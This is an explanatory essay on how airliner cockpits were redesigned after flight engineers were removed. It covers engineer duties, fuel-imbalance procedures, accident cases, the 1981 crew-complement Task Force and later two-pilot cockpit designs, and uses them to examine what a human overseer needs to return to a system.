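# How systems are redesigned after human overseers leave, and why it is hard to bring them back

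## What did flight engineers do, and what does an overseer need in order to return?

A flight engineer is the third member of an airliner's cockpit crew, alongside the captain and the first officer. Airlines carried one on large jets such as the Boeing 727, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the early Boeing 747. The two pilots flew the aircraft, and the engineer ran the machinery that supplied fuel, electricity, hydraulic pressure and air. Manufacturers designed the next generation of jets for two pilots. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) judged this arrangement safe.

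The job matters outside aviation because the engineer was, among other things, an overseer, meaning a person who watches a process, can understand its state, and has the means and authority to change or stop it. Organisations often remove overseers once the machinery seems reliable enough. A common worry is that they cannot easily reverse the decision, because whatever they build afterwards has no place for an overseer. Judging that worry requires knowing what an overseer needs in order to work. The 727 is a useful example because physical features of its cockpit met most of those needs.

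### The engineer's panel

On the 727, the engineer sat behind the first officer, facing sideways towards a wall of gauges, switches and lights. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA study of cockpit design, described the engineer's primary task as "the operation and surveillance" of four subsystems: electrical, hydraulic, fuel and pneumatic (the compressed air that feeds the cabin and several other systems).

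*System Descriptions* (2020), a set of technical notes on the 727, shows how detailed the panel was. The panel held the fuel quantity gauges, the switches for the two air-conditioning units, the temperature selectors for the cockpit and cabin, and the switches that heated the fuel to keep ice from clogging the filters. A light in the lower right corner came on when the electronic equipment wasn't getting enough cooling air.

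Some of this work was normally automatic. A regulator held the cabin temperature. If it failed, the engineer turned the selector against a spring into its manual position, which disconnected the regulator, and then nudged the air valve towards warm or cold by hand. Some aircraft also had automatic cooling doors on the air-conditioning units. An engineer who had to work them manually was expected to reproduce the automatic schedule of 125 degrees Celsius below 10,000 feet, falling steadily to 45 degrees at 30,000 feet.

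The subsystems also affected one another. The cooling fan on a single air-conditioning unit drew about ten kilowatts, making it one of the heaviest loads on the electrical system. Fluid from one of the two main hydraulic systems passed through a heat exchanger inside the left wing's fuel tank, and *System Descriptions* warns against running that system's pumps with less than 1,300 pounds of fuel in the tank. An engineer choosing which tank to burn fuel from therefore also had to consider the hydraulics.

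### Correcting a fuel imbalance

The 727 had a main fuel tank for each of its three engines, in the left wing, the centre and the right wing. Engines do not burn fuel at exactly the same rate, so the fuel levels in the wing tanks become unequal over a flight, and the heavier wing tends to drop. NATA's *727 Fuel System*, a training document from a US aviation trade association, gives each wing tank a capacity of 11,500 pounds and sets the maximum imbalance at 1,000 pounds.

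The engineer could not pump fuel from the heavy side to the light side in flight, but could feed any engine from any tank through a shared pipe called the crossfeed manifold. The engineer therefore levelled the wings by running the engines from the fuller tank.

Suppose the right fuel tank reads 800 pounds more than the left. The engineer first has to work out why. The ordinary explanation is that the engines burned fuel unevenly, but a leak on the left can produce the same readings. If there is a leak, feeding the left engine from the right tank may drain that fuel through it too.

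If the difference is harmless, the engineer checks that the pumps in the right tank are running, opens the crossfeed valves for the left and right engines, and only then switches off the pumps in the left tank. The left pumps must be off because fuel flows from higher pressure to lower. King Air Magazine (2015) describes crossfeed on a much smaller twin-engined aircraft, but its three conditions also apply here: pressure from the supplying tank, an open path, and no opposing pressure from the other side.

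The engineer then watches the fuel gauges. A later issue of King Air Magazine says the pilot's handbook leaves out two critical steps: confirming that the level in the fuller tank is falling, and stopping when the two sides match. Forgetting to stop creates the opposite imbalance. Once the gauges match, the engineer turns the left pumps back on and closes the valves.

The engineer had to be able to see the quantity in each tank and reach the valves and the switches for eight pumps (two in each wing tank, four in the centre). The engineer also had to know several things that no gauge displayed, including the order in which to do all this.

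The order mattered a great deal on the night of 14 June 1996, aboard a 727 that the parcel carrier UPS was repositioning, with no passengers or cargo customers' deadlines.

The *Aviation Investigation Factual Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, describes a flight to Chicago O'Hare. Before the descent, the flight engineer set out to balance the fuel in the three tanks because the right one read slightly high. The crew turned off the centre tank's pumps before opening the crossfeed valve for the middle engine. All three engines lost power, and the generators failed too. The crew restored engine power about 1,000 feet above the ground, on the approach to the airport, and nobody was hurt.

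Investigators worked out the mechanism over months of rig and flight tests. With its tank pumps off, an engine has to draw its own fuel from the tank by suction, and air and vapour come out of the fuel and collect in the pipes. When the crossfeed valve opens, pressurised fuel rushes into those pockets and then slows abruptly at the engine's own pump. This pressure spike puts out that engine and travels back through the open manifold to the others in just under a second.

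This aircraft had been converted to Rolls-Royce engines but kept its original tanks, valves and pumps. Crews made ten test flights with converted 727s and produced multiple engine failures on nine of them; on the other, they had set up the fuel system wrongly. One flight with the original engines produced none, which suggests that the conversion mattered, though a single flight is weak evidence that the old engines were immune. UPS afterwards changed its procedures so that crews would keep positive fuel pressure at every engine at all times.

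### Four requirements for re-entry

Re-entry is a person's return to effective oversight or operation of a system that has been running without one. The fuel task suggests that re-entry requires four things.

The returning person needs an **interface**, meaning the displays, controls and records through which a person sees and changes what a system is doing. The flight engineer needed both tank gauges and valves, because an engineer with only gauges could have done no more than watch an imbalance grow, and one with only valves could have caused an imbalance without knowing, which would have been worse. An interface can also be too simple. Billings warned that when a simple display hides a complex system, problems may stay out of sight until a difficult emergency.

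**Habitability** means the conditions that let a person be present and work. In an aircraft these are space, a seat and breathable air, and the 727's engineer controlled the cockpit's air supply from the same panel as the other systems. Habitability also includes pace. A fuel imbalance usually builds slowly enough for someone to notice it, think and act. The pressure spike travelled from one engine to the next in a second, too fast for anyone to step in, so the only useful oversight was choosing the right order beforehand. Billings made the general point that people cannot absorb very large amounts of raw information in a short time. In a digital process, which has no cabin, habitability means a pace, volume and format that a person can manage.

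The third requirement is **skill**, the knowledge and practice to read the interface correctly and choose the right action. The *Flight Engineer Written Test Guide*, published in the 1970s by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, describes the engineer as "primarily a technical expert". One route to the certificate was three years of practical maintenance work plus at least five hours of flight training in the engineer's duties. Graduates and experienced pilots had shorter routes. The FAA's *Flight Engineer Practical Test Standard* (1999) requires candidates to identify and handle "subtle system failures", including fuel imbalance, slow hydraulic leaks and minor electrical overloads. Under that standard, candidates can use simulators only for abnormal and emergency procedures. They must demonstrate normal procedures in a real aircraft, so new engineers can be certified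 only if someone still has an aircraft with an engineer's station.

The last requirement is **authority**, the recognised power to act on what one sees or to make others act. The engineer had authority over the pumps and valves but not over the flight. On 28 December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173, a three-crew DC-8, circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while dealing with a landing gear fault. The FAA's *fuel time line* (2022) records the engineer reporting at 18:09 that the fuel total was down to "one", and remarking less than two minutes later, "I told you we had four". By 18:13 the engines were stopping. Ten of the 189 people aboard died, including the engineer, according to the NTSB's *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, N8082U*.

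The accident was only partly a case of a captain ignoring an expert. The NTSB (1979) blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and to respond properly to the crew's advisories, but it also found that the other two crew members either did not fully grasp the danger or did not get their concern across. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, a later review of the accident's lessons, adds that nobody in the cockpit related the remaining fuel to the flying time needed to reach the airport. Skill and attention therefore failed too, but even an engineer who had worked out exactly when the tanks would run dry could have ended the holding pattern only by persuading the captain.

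Having more of one requirement does not make up for lacking another. The UPS engineer had a seat, the gauges, the switches and the right to use them, but lacked one piece of knowledge about the converted aircraft. A fully qualified engineer in a spare seat with no panel can do little more than give advice. A complete panel is of little use in a compartment without air, and a perfect record of events is of little use if it scrolls past faster than anyone can read.

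### The claim, and three strengths of it

The claim to test is that once an organisation removes the person who watched over a system, designers of later versions stop allowing for that person. The interface, a workspace fit for a person, the skill and the authority would then disappear, perhaps at different speeds. Bringing the person back would become expensive because someone would have to rebuild whatever had gone.

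Any of these links may fail. Designers might keep the manual controls for another reason, such as letting the pilots deal with breakdowns. The order of events is also open to question. Billings credits automation with making it feasible to certify complex aircraft for two-person crews. If that is right, at least some of the redesign came before the engineer's removal and helped to cause it, so the removal cannot explain the loss of every control.

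People who make the claim also mean different things by it, and each version needs different evidence:

- **Return is impossible.** A single engineer back at work on an aircraft that had lost the post would refute this, at least as a general rule. The time allowed matters, though. A factory might fit a new panel in a year, but a crew in trouble cannot fit one before landing.
- **Return is costly.** One successful return does not refute this version. What counts is the bill, in money, time and retraining, and how it compares with the cost of having kept the place open.
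- **Return is merely unlikely.** This could be true even where return is cheap, simply because nobody misses the engineer. A long period without any returns supports this version and leaves the question of cost open.

The flight engineer is also an imperfect model for a pure supervisor, because the engineer operated systems as well as overseeing them. When an airline dropped the post, someone or something else had to work the pumps and valves, which forced a redesign. When a supervisor who only watches leaves, the process may continue exactly as before, so there is less pressure to redesign it and people are less likely to notice the loss.

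Flight engineers also kept up their skills by working on the subsystems during every flight, whereas someone who only supervises may go months without operating anything. Billings saw a similar problem among pilots whose automation carried out the whole flight unless they objected, and warned that this could markedly reduce their involvement. The flight engineer's history may therefore lead us to overestimate how much redesign follows an overseer's removal, and to underestimate how quickly a person who only watches loses the ability to step in.

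## Why did airlines stop carrying flight engineers?

Airlines stopped carrying flight engineers mostly by buying aircraft that had no place for one, while engineers kept working aboard the older jets. The US government had to decide whether two pilots could fly the new models safely. It settled the matter in 1981, after airlines, manufacturers and unions had argued for more than thirty years about the third crew member. The dispute involved jobs and costs as well as safety.

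### The 80,000-pound rule

The first flight engineers were mechanics. According to FAA World (1981), the FAA's staff magazine, Pan American put one aboard its Fokkers in 1933 because the airline flew to parts of Latin America with few repair facilities. By 1940, when TWA assigned an engineer to the four-engined Boeing 307, the job had become relieving the pilots of manual tasks. The number of these tasks kept growing. Pilots counted 188 items needing their attention in the cockpit of the twin-engined DC-3 and 445 in the four-engined DC-6. Lockheed's Constellation had 629, but Lockheed gave 395 of them to an engineer with a separate panel, leaving the pilots with 234.

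After a run of fatal crashes in early 1947, President Truman appointed a board of inquiry. It asked the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which wrote the safety rules at the time, to reconsider crew complement, the number and kind of crew members who fly an aircraft. In April 1948 the CAB required a flight engineer on every four-engined airliner with a maximum take-off weight above 80,000 pounds.

Weight is a poor measure of how much work a cockpit demands. Nick Komons, the FAA historian who wrote the magazine's account and later a book on the dispute, *The third man* (1987), called the rule odd. None of the crashes had happened because the plane lacked an engineer, and the weight threshold exempted the 73,000-pound DC-4, the type involved in most of them. The rule did cover the DC-6, which was already flying with two pilots and had no engineer's station.

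The Board also let airlines decide whether the engineer should be a mechanic or a pilot, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) and the Flight Engineers' International Association fought over the job. Some airlines avoided strikes by carrying both a mechanic and a third pilot, which made a crew of four, although the extra pilot had no real duties. By the time the fight ended in the 1960s, ALPA controlled the third seat on all but four US airlines. At Delta and the airlines that copied it, that seat was the first step towards becoming a captain. Mechanics had lost much of their place in the cockpit before the engineer's post itself came under threat, so the later dispute was largely about a third pilot.

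### The workload test

In April 1965 the FAA replaced the weight rule with a test of workload. By then, automation and better cockpit layouts had made it possible to give most of the engineer's duties to machines or the pilots. According to McLucas and colleagues, Douglas sent the FAA photographs of a two-person cockpit mock-up for its DC-9 on 20 May 1963, almost two years before the new rule allowed such a design. The FAA certified the DC-9 for two pilots in 1965 and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

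Section 25.1523 of the airworthiness standards, *Minimum flight crew* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), requires a crew "sufficient for safe operation", considering the workload on each person, how easily the right person can reach and use the controls, and the kind of flying the aircraft will do. The code's *Appendix D to Part 25* (2011) lists six functions that the crew must cover: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions. The fifth was the flight engineer's job, but the list does not require a separate person to do it.

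The FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), a guide for manufacturers, describes how the test works. The manufacturer usually starts with a time-line analysis, which compares the time tasks take with the time available. If a pilot has 60 seconds between two points on an approach and the tasks there take 45, the workload is 75 per cent. No fixed percentage counts as a pass. Analysts look for places where the workload is higher in the new cockpit than in one already in service, and examine those more closely.

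Pilots then fly the aircraft on realistic routes, with heavy traffic, bad weather and long working days. They take off with some equipment already broken, deal with further failures, and show that one pilot can land safely if the other collapses. Afterwards they compare the workload with that of aircraft they know. The measurements support these judgements but cannot replace them. The certification team has to agree that the proposed crew can do everything in Appendix D.

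The DC-9-80, a stretched DC-9 that Douglas submitted in August 1977, went through an earlier version of this process. The FAA found that ten cockpit changes reduced the pilots' workload compared with the previous model, nine of them by removing a task. The test programme included more than 1,000 flight hours, and FAA staff took part in about 40 per cent of them. In one phase, called a "mini-airline", each crew flew airline-like schedules for three days in a row while evaluators recorded sound and video. The evaluators all agreed that two pilots were enough, and the FAA certified the aircraft on that basis in August 1980.

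Douglas compared the workload of the DC-9-80 with that of the older DC-9-50, and Boeing compared the 757 and 767 with the 737. A new cockpit could pass such a test even if its workload was slightly too high for two pilots, as long as the older cockpit's workload was at least as high. The older aircraft's years of service offered some protection against this, but only if the harm from overwork was large enough to show up in accident records.

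The test also determines only whether the proposed crew is sufficient, not whether a larger one would do better. ALPA wanted the FAA to test both crew sizes. The FAA replied that the law allowed it only to accept or reject the design a manufacturer submitted. In its 1993 guide, the FAA acknowledged that the design usually fixes the crew size "from the outset", and it expected manufacturers to solve any workload problem by changing the systems or procedures. A manufacturer could propose a larger crew instead, but by then it would already have laid out the cockpit for two.

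### Three crew members or two

ALPA began resisting soon after the rule changed. In November 1966 it adopted Article XX, a policy demanding three pilots on all future jet and turboprop airliners except stretched versions of existing twin-jets. According to the second part of the history in FAA World (1981), it won a third pilot on several airlines' 737s for a time, and in 1974 it removed the exception for stretched versions. The policy therefore committed ALPA to opposing a two-pilot crew on the DC-9-80, a stretched DC-9.

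The union argued that three pilots were safer than two, not that two were unsafe. Its president, J. J. O'Donnell, compared the third pilot to the backup systems that designers give an aircraft in case the main ones fail. On this view, it was no objection that a third person was redundant in a cockpit designed for two, because the union wanted that redundancy.

It made more specific criticisms of the workload test. Averages hide peaks. If pilots' workload is 30 per cent in one minute and 100 per cent in the next, the average is 65 per cent, but in the second minute they have no time for anything unexpected. Time-line analysis also counts hand movements and data entries but not thinking, as Douglas conceded. This mattered because the new automation gave pilots systems to monitor in place of tasks to perform.

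The unions' argument that newer technology failed more often was weaker, because they compared aircraft of different sizes and ages. In one case they compared an engine in its third full year of service with one that had been flying for thirteen years. When McLucas and colleagues compared the two engines at the same age, the newer one had the lower shutdown rate in seven of its first eight years.

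Pilots argued more convincingly that, because airlines may dispatch an aircraft with certain equipment out of order, the automation that had justified removing the third crew member might not be working on a given day. Manufacturers, airlines and the FAA accepted that certification should examine combinations of such failures more thoroughly.

Both unions also wanted a third crew member to look for other aircraft. The manufacturers answered that someone in the third seat could see little of the sky. McLucas and colleagues added that the unions were asking for a sideways-facing engineer's panel, which would turn that person away from the windows and could block part of the view.

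Manufacturers and airlines had reasons beyond cost and convenience for wanting a crew of two. They argued that automation left a third crew member with too little to do, and that a bored one might distract the pilots by talking at the wrong moment. They said two people coordinate and check each other more closely than three. They argued that even the risk of incapacitation favoured two, because if an engineer collapsed, one of the pilots would have to leave the controls to work the engineer's panel, whereas if one of two pilots collapsed, the other could reach everything. They also preferred to keep interruptions from the cabin out of the cockpit rather than employ someone to handle them.

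There was little evidence on whether the third crew member caught mistakes. In an NTSB study of landing accidents, third crew members were aboard for twelve of the approaches and warned of a deviation in only two. But a study of accidents leaves out every flight on which a warning prevented one.

### The Task Force's inquiry

ALPA planned a one-day national stoppage for 2 March 1981. The new Reagan administration averted it by promising an independent review, and O'Donnell promised to accept the result. The President appointed former FAA head John McLucas, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the Air Force to complete the review within 120 days. They held ten days of public hearings, borrowed specialists from NASA and the Air Force, visited manufacturers in the US and Europe, and rode in the cockpits of dozens of flights.

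They wrote that it was equally mistaken to suppose that the unions cared only about jobs or that the manufacturers and airlines cared only about profit. Unnecessary crew could bankrupt the airlines that employed the pilots, and crashes would ruin companies that had cut crews too far. They also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever arrangement they were used to, and that only those who flew in crews of three doubted that two were as safe.

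Both sides had brought accident studies, and the results depended heavily on which accidents the analysts left out. An FAA study had found a significantly lower accident rate for two-crew aircraft. When the Task Force applied the FAA's criteria consistently, it excluded 50 more accidents, and the two-crew rate became slightly higher than the three-crew rate, though not significantly. The Task Force thought Boeing's data were sound but did not show that either crew size was better. ALPA had made the three-crew record look better by comparing it with a two-crew group that included turboprops, which had more accidents.

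The Task Force therefore made its own count of accidents to US scheduled passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It found 230, of which 74 were "crew-related", meaning investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor. It also compared reports of near collisions from 1975 to 1980.

| Events | Two-crew aircraft | Three-crew aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
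| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| Near collisions, per million departures | 15.09 | 25.17 |
| Near collisions, per million flight hours | 16.02 | 15.19 |

The first row shows the only statistically significant difference among the accident rates, and it appears to favour two-person cockpit crews. Most of the difference came from the Boeing 747, whose record consisted mainly of injuries in turbulence, which are weak evidence about how many people should be in the cockpit.

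Crew-related accidents are more relevant. Two-crew aircraft had slightly fewer of them per departure than three-crew aircraft but more per hour, because their shorter flights meant far more take-offs and landings for each hour in the air. Dividing one rate by the other gives an average flight of about 55 minutes for two-crew aircraft and about an hour and 50 minutes for three-crew aircraft. The Task Force preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports. That is reasonable, but both comparisons rest on few accidents. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents on two-crew aircraft and 51 on three-crew aircraft, and five more on two-crew aircraft would have reversed the order per departure.

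The aircraft also differed in many ways besides crew size. The 737 offered the fairest comparison because some airlines flew it with two people and others with three, but the Task Force found no significant difference there either. It also searched the files on all 74 crew-related accidents, but no investigator had considered crew size as a cause, even indirectly.

Other records were also inconclusive. Two-person and three-person crews broke flying rules at similar rates. Three-person crews reported many more near collisions per departure, but reporting was voluntary, and a crew with an extra lookout may notice more of them. In a separate set of near-collision reports from three-person crews who saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person saw it first in 37 per cent of cases. There were only twelve mid-air collisions in thirteen years, too few to compare.

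The unions' best evidence came from NASA's voluntary incident reports. Two-pilot crews appeared significantly more likely than three-person crews to report straying from their assigned altitude, and they also reported more trouble with distractions. The Task Force analyzed the reports and found the same pattern as ALPA, but gave them little weight because nobody had verified them, the crew size often had to be inferred from the narrative, and the same difference did not appear in accidents or violations. Still, a third crew member might catch many small errors without visibly changing the number of accidents, since very few small errors lead to accidents.

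McLucas and colleagues called the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and judged that two-person crews were "at least as safe". The second claim is slightly stronger than the first. Two-crew jets had made more than 19 million departures over 14 years, so a large increase in risk was unlikely, but the data could not rule out a small increase or decrease.

### Aircraft that had not yet flown passengers

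The Task Force found that the DC-9-80 had been properly certified and that a third crew member would not be justified on safety grounds. The Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 had not yet been certified. The Task Force concluded that as designed they "potentially can be operated safely by a crew of two", but said that it could not prejudge the tests and that there was not yet enough evidence that the Boeings met every crew requirement. It saw no reason why a large aircraft should need a crew of more than two, provided that airlines supplied relief crews on flights of more than about eight hours.

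Crew size on these aircraft was still partly a matter of choice. Boeing had planned three cockpit layouts for the 767 by the end of 1978, according to its *767-300 Flight Deck*, and in 1981 it expected to certify a three-crew version in July 1982 and a two-crew version the following February. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* recounts that Eastern Air Lines, the 757's launch customer, had agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member. The verdict removed the main safety argument for a third crew member before the aircraft entered service.

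The Task Force accepted several of the unions' complaints about the test itself. It recommended that airline pilots join the FAA's evaluation teams, that manufacturers make more use of simulators, and that the FAA write the missing chapter on minimum crews in its flight-test manual. The last of these led to the 1993 guide. The Task Force would not recommend testing each new aircraft with both two- and three-person crews, because differences in training, procedures and personalities would hide any effect of crew size. This was a fair point about measurement, but it meant that nobody would run the experiment the unions thought decisive.

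### What the third seat cost

According to one estimate in FAA World, a third crew member cost an airline $200,000 a year for each jet, or $10 million a year for a fleet of 50. The cost was high because the airline needed four crews to keep one aircraft in full use, and it had to train them and pay them for time on duty when they were not flying.

Airlines had become less able to afford such costs. The price of jet fuel rose 55 per cent between 1979 and 1980, and deregulation had exposed airlines to cheaper competitors. The DC-9-80 was 40 per cent more fuel-efficient than the 727, but an extra salary reduced the saving. Boeing had believed since the 1970s that the 757 and 767 would need a two-person cockpit, at least as an option, to sell over the long term. Cost therefore influenced the designs years before the Task Force considered their safety.

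It influenced the pilots too. United's pilots had led the opposition to two-person crews, but on 13 August 1981, six weeks after the Task Force reported, they ratified a contract allowing two on the 737. A union official said the extra pilot had "put us in a very unfavorable competitive position". ALPA's own later account, by Freeze in *Aviation's Safeguard*, says the union agreed only after rigorous testing had proved two pilots safe. The timing fits both explanations. The Task Force gave the union a respectable reason to concede, and competition made holding out expensive for its members.

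The same contract covered the 767, which United did not expect to receive until the second half of 1982. United's pilots agreed to fly the plane with whatever crew size the FAA certified, and Boeing was already designing it for a crew of two.

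## How was the cockpit redesigned for two pilots?

Boeing, Airbus and Douglas each divided the flight engineer's work differently between the pilots and the machinery, and their choices determined how much a person in the cockpit could still see and control.

The earlier two-crew jets changed fairly little. Billings mentions cabin signs that came on automatically, an air-conditioning unit that shut down if an engine failed on take-off, and an electrical system that dropped some of its load when a generator failed. He called this approach piecemeal because designers still treated each subsystem in isolation and failures remained complicated to handle. The larger changes came in the 1980s, when screens replaced many of the gauges.

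### Four ways to show a fault

Boeing gave the 757 and 767 a need-to-know display, which shows the crew only what requires their action. When the pilots have to deal with a failure, a short text message appears on a screen. They look it up in a printed handbook and carry out a list of actions, which Boeing had considerably simplified. The cockpit has no diagrams of the subsystems, because Boeing assumed that a crew following the list would not need them.

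In the Airbus A310, one screen shows the fault as a text message, and another shows a diagram of the affected subsystem with the condition of its parts. The pilots still work through a paper checklist, but the diagram is their main way of finding out what the subsystem is doing.

Boeing partly adopted Airbus's approach in the 747-400, the first 747 for a crew of two. It added diagrams to inform the pilots, but they still acted on text messages and paper checklists. According to Boeing's *747 Mockup Flightdeck*, a caption in the company's picture archive, digital equipment reduced the number of lights, gauges and switches from 971 to 365. This 62 per cent cut did not mean an equal loss of information, because one screen can show in turn what dozens of gauges used to show all at once.

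Douglas went furthest with the MD-11, a long-range development of the three-crew DC-10 that entered service in 1990. The company's analysts found that automating the subsystems could greatly reduce the pilots' workload. Its chief of MD-11 operations said that when the designers already knew what the pilot should do, the strategy was "don't tell him, do it". Computers called aircraft system controllers detect most failures and rearrange the equipment to cope with them, and the pilots receive an alert about what has already been done. Douglas avoided full automation only for actions that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its flight.

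### A failed generator in three cockpits

If a generator fails during cruise on a 727, which has one on each of its three engines, the engineer sees a warning light come on at the side panel and the meter for that generator drop to zero. The engineer checks that the other two can carry the load and, if they can't, switches off something nonessential, such as the galley ovens. The engineer then tries to reset the generator and tells the captain the result, while the pilots keep flying. The meters for the two remaining generators stay in view for the rest of the flight, so the engineer can see if either is approaching its limit.

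This arrangement depended on someone looking at the panel. The Flight Safety Foundation points out that the generator lights in older cockpits were somewhere overhead and were useless to a pilot who didn't see them. The flight engineer sat in front of these lights and was responsible for watching them.

On a 767, electronic equipment detects the generator failure. Automatic switches connect the dead side of the electrical system to the working generator and disconnect some less important loads. A message naming the failed generator then appears on the screen. One pilot flies while the other finds the right page in the handbook and works the switches on the overhead panel, typically trying a reset and, if that fails, starting the spare generator in the tail. The message stays until the fault clears, so the pilots know that the generator is off, but they have no diagram of what the other one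 is now supplying.

On an MD-11, equipment detects a generator failure, disconnects the generator and shares its load among the others. An alert appears, and the button for the electrical system lights up. When a pilot presses the button, a diagram shows what has failed, what the equipment has done and how the failure will affect the rest of the flight. Viewing the diagram cancels the alert. The pilots don't need to hurry, because the equipment has already taken the necessary action.

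Billings illustrates the MD-11's sequence with a hydraulic leak. The controller detects low fluid in one hydraulic system and shuts off that system's two pumps. The diagram shows the depleted reservoir, and a list beside it warns the pilots that the flight controls will be less effective and that they should not extend the flaps beyond 35 degrees.

The MD-11's pilots have less to do than the 767's, yet they get a fuller picture of the subsystem. However, they get it only after the decision, and its accuracy depends on the sensors. Billings notes that a failed sensor could produce the same diagram as a real leak, so the pilots would have to work out which had occurred. A faulty gauge could also mislead a 727 engineer, but the pumps would have kept running until the engineer switched them off.

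### What went and what stayed

The changes in these cockpits fall into four groups, which matter differently to anyone who might later want to put an overseer back.

| Change | Examples | What a returning overseer would find |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The side panel, the engineer's seat, hundreds of separate lights and gauges | No place to work from |
| Hidden | Diagrams that appear on request; faults that only mechanics see, on the ground | Information that exists, for those who know to ask and have access |
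| Automated | Dropping electrical load; shutting off the pumps of a leaking hydraulic system | A task already completed, with a report of the result |
| Kept | Overhead switches, the MD-11's manual mode, paper checklists | Working controls, within the pilots' reach |

Information hidden from the pilots is the easiest to restore, because the aircraft already collects it. In 1991, many aircraft computers had two processors, so that one could carry on if the other failed. Often nothing in the cockpit showed that one had failed, although the computer recorded the failure for the mechanics, and on some aircraft the pilots could look it up during cruise. Billings saw a case for not alerting the pilots, because if they can always take over by hand, they need a warning only when they have to do so. But he also saw a case for letting them know that they no longer had a backup. Telling them would take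 only a new message, whereas restoring the side panel would mean rebuilding part of the cockpit.

The manual controls kept in the new cockpits are the strongest evidence here that designers still provide for human control after the specialist has gone. On the new screen-equipped aircraft, pilots could still operate every subsystem by hand from the overhead panel. The MD-11's pilots could switch any subsystem to manual, though they then lost the controller's protection. If both channels of a controller failed, the subsystem switched to manual automatically.

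Airlines and manufacturers had a commercial reason to let the pilots run everything from the overhead switches. An aircraft cannot depart if an essential system is broken, so they wanted as few essential systems as possible. With the switches available, a broken diagram screen did not have to ground the aircraft. The manual controls survived because they were useful to the airline and the two pilots. Nobody kept them for a third person, who would have had at most an observer seat with no panel in front of it.

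Lighted push-buttons replaced many toggle switches, and designers arranged them as a diagram of the subsystem. Under what manufacturers called the "dark cockpit" idea, a button lights up only if it needs attention. This made the panel much tidier, but the buttons were all the same size and shape, so pilots could no longer easily find one by feel. Older pilots also had trouble reading the small labels overhead.

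Keeping manual controls also carried a risk. Billings reports that the crews of two 767s shut off the fuel to both engines shortly after take-off, believing they were operating the electronic engine controllers. He suggests that designers consider requiring confirmation for such dangerous actions.

Some of the flight engineer's troubleshooting also remained. If the compartment that holds the MD-11's electronics overheats, the pilots follow a checklist, first checking that the air system is in manual and that one supply of hot air is off. If the alert remains, they turn off two of the air-conditioning units. Once it clears, they turn the units back on one at a time to see which one brings the alert back. A flight engineer would have recognised this method, but one of the two pilots now has to carry it out, even though Douglas had automated the aircraft more heavily than any of its rivals.

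### The missing panel

The unions had foreseen part of this in 1981, before the 757 and 767 had carried any passengers, when they argued that leaving out a third crew member's panel had made the design worse. McLucas and colleagues record three complaints. The engineer's duties would pass largely to the pilots. Information the crew needed about the subsystems would be missing, or at least not continuously available. Some tasks would also take more steps with the new flight management system, the computer that holds the route and guides the aircraft along it. The unions accepted the new technology but wanted it used only in three-person cockpits until more was known about its effect on the crew. They admitted they had not had full access to the design.

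Boeing answered that automatic equipment would operate the subsystems, monitor them and determine their condition "more reliably and more accurately than a third crew member could". It expected the pilots' workload to be no higher than on the 737, and said that automating routine tasks would give them more time to look out, scan their instruments and make decisions. It also predicted that the electronic flight instruments would run for 1,500 hours between failures, compared with 1,200 for the 747's electromechanical ones. This compared two kinds of instrument, so it didn't show whether either would do better than an engineer.

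The reply did not really answer the complaint about information. Boeing argued that pilots would not need to see everything a flight engineer saw, because the equipment would monitor it for them. The complaint was largely correct about the two aircraft. Billings confirms that they had no subsystem diagrams, although the text messages conveyed a good deal about the aircraft's condition. Whether the lack of diagrams was a defect depends on whether pilots ever need more than the message and the checklist.

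Ten years later, designers and pilots were still arguing about how much detail to show the crew about a failure. Designers feared that a crew with a detailed picture would improvise instead of following a checklist that was sufficient, and improvising had already caused serious incidents. Pilots replied that manufacturers cannot foresee every fault. They cited a Lockheed L-1011, flown by a crew of three, that landed safely at Los Angeles after a control surface failed in a way no checklist covered.

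The two sides were thinking of different failures. When the manufacturer has foreseen a fault, the checklist is probably better than anything a crew will invent under pressure. But an overseer is most valuable in failures that nobody foresaw, and a need-to-know display helps least in those because its designers had to decide in advance what the crew would need to know.

The other two complaints were also partly justified. Billings observed that complicated failures could give each member of a two-person crew more to do. He also found that the flight management computers were so cumbersome to reprogram that it was often easier for pilots to switch to a simpler form of automation. And he disagreed with McLucas and colleagues' finding that automating the DC-9-80 had changed how many tasks the pilots had but not the nature of those tasks. He thought automation had led pilots to handle the controls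 less and do more mental work to keep track of what the equipment was doing.

Later cockpits restored much of the missing information, though not always in permanent view. *Information Management on the Flight Deck of Highly Automated Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), written for the FAA, compared the Boeing 737-500, which entered service in 1990, with the 787 of 2011, and the Airbus A320 with the A350. The newer aircraft presented more information. The 787's pilots can call up subsystem diagrams, which the 737-500 lacked, and when a fault occurs, the right electronic checklist either appears automatically or is available through a link. The overhead panel has kept roughly the same layout, but some switches are gone, including those for the heaters that keep ice off the airspeed probes. These heaters now work automatically.

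But on the 787, pilots have to select a screen page to see the state of the doors, the hydraulic fluid or the crew's oxygen. This is what the unions meant by information that was not continuously available. Pilots told Sarter that they had found things more easily on older aircraft, where everything had a fixed place. One pilot reported always having to check which half of a screen was active before deciding where to put a display. In response, some airlines prescribe which page should be on which screen in each phase of flight, and some pilots dislike losing the choice.

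All four of these aircraft have two-person crews, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing the engineer. It also focuses on information for controlling the flight path, and Sarter found little empirical evidence of how the changes affect pilots' performance. The 787 does show, however, that designers can bring subsystem information back to the cockpit years after the engineer has left, as they did here for the pilots, who had always wanted it.

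### Simple displays and complex machinery

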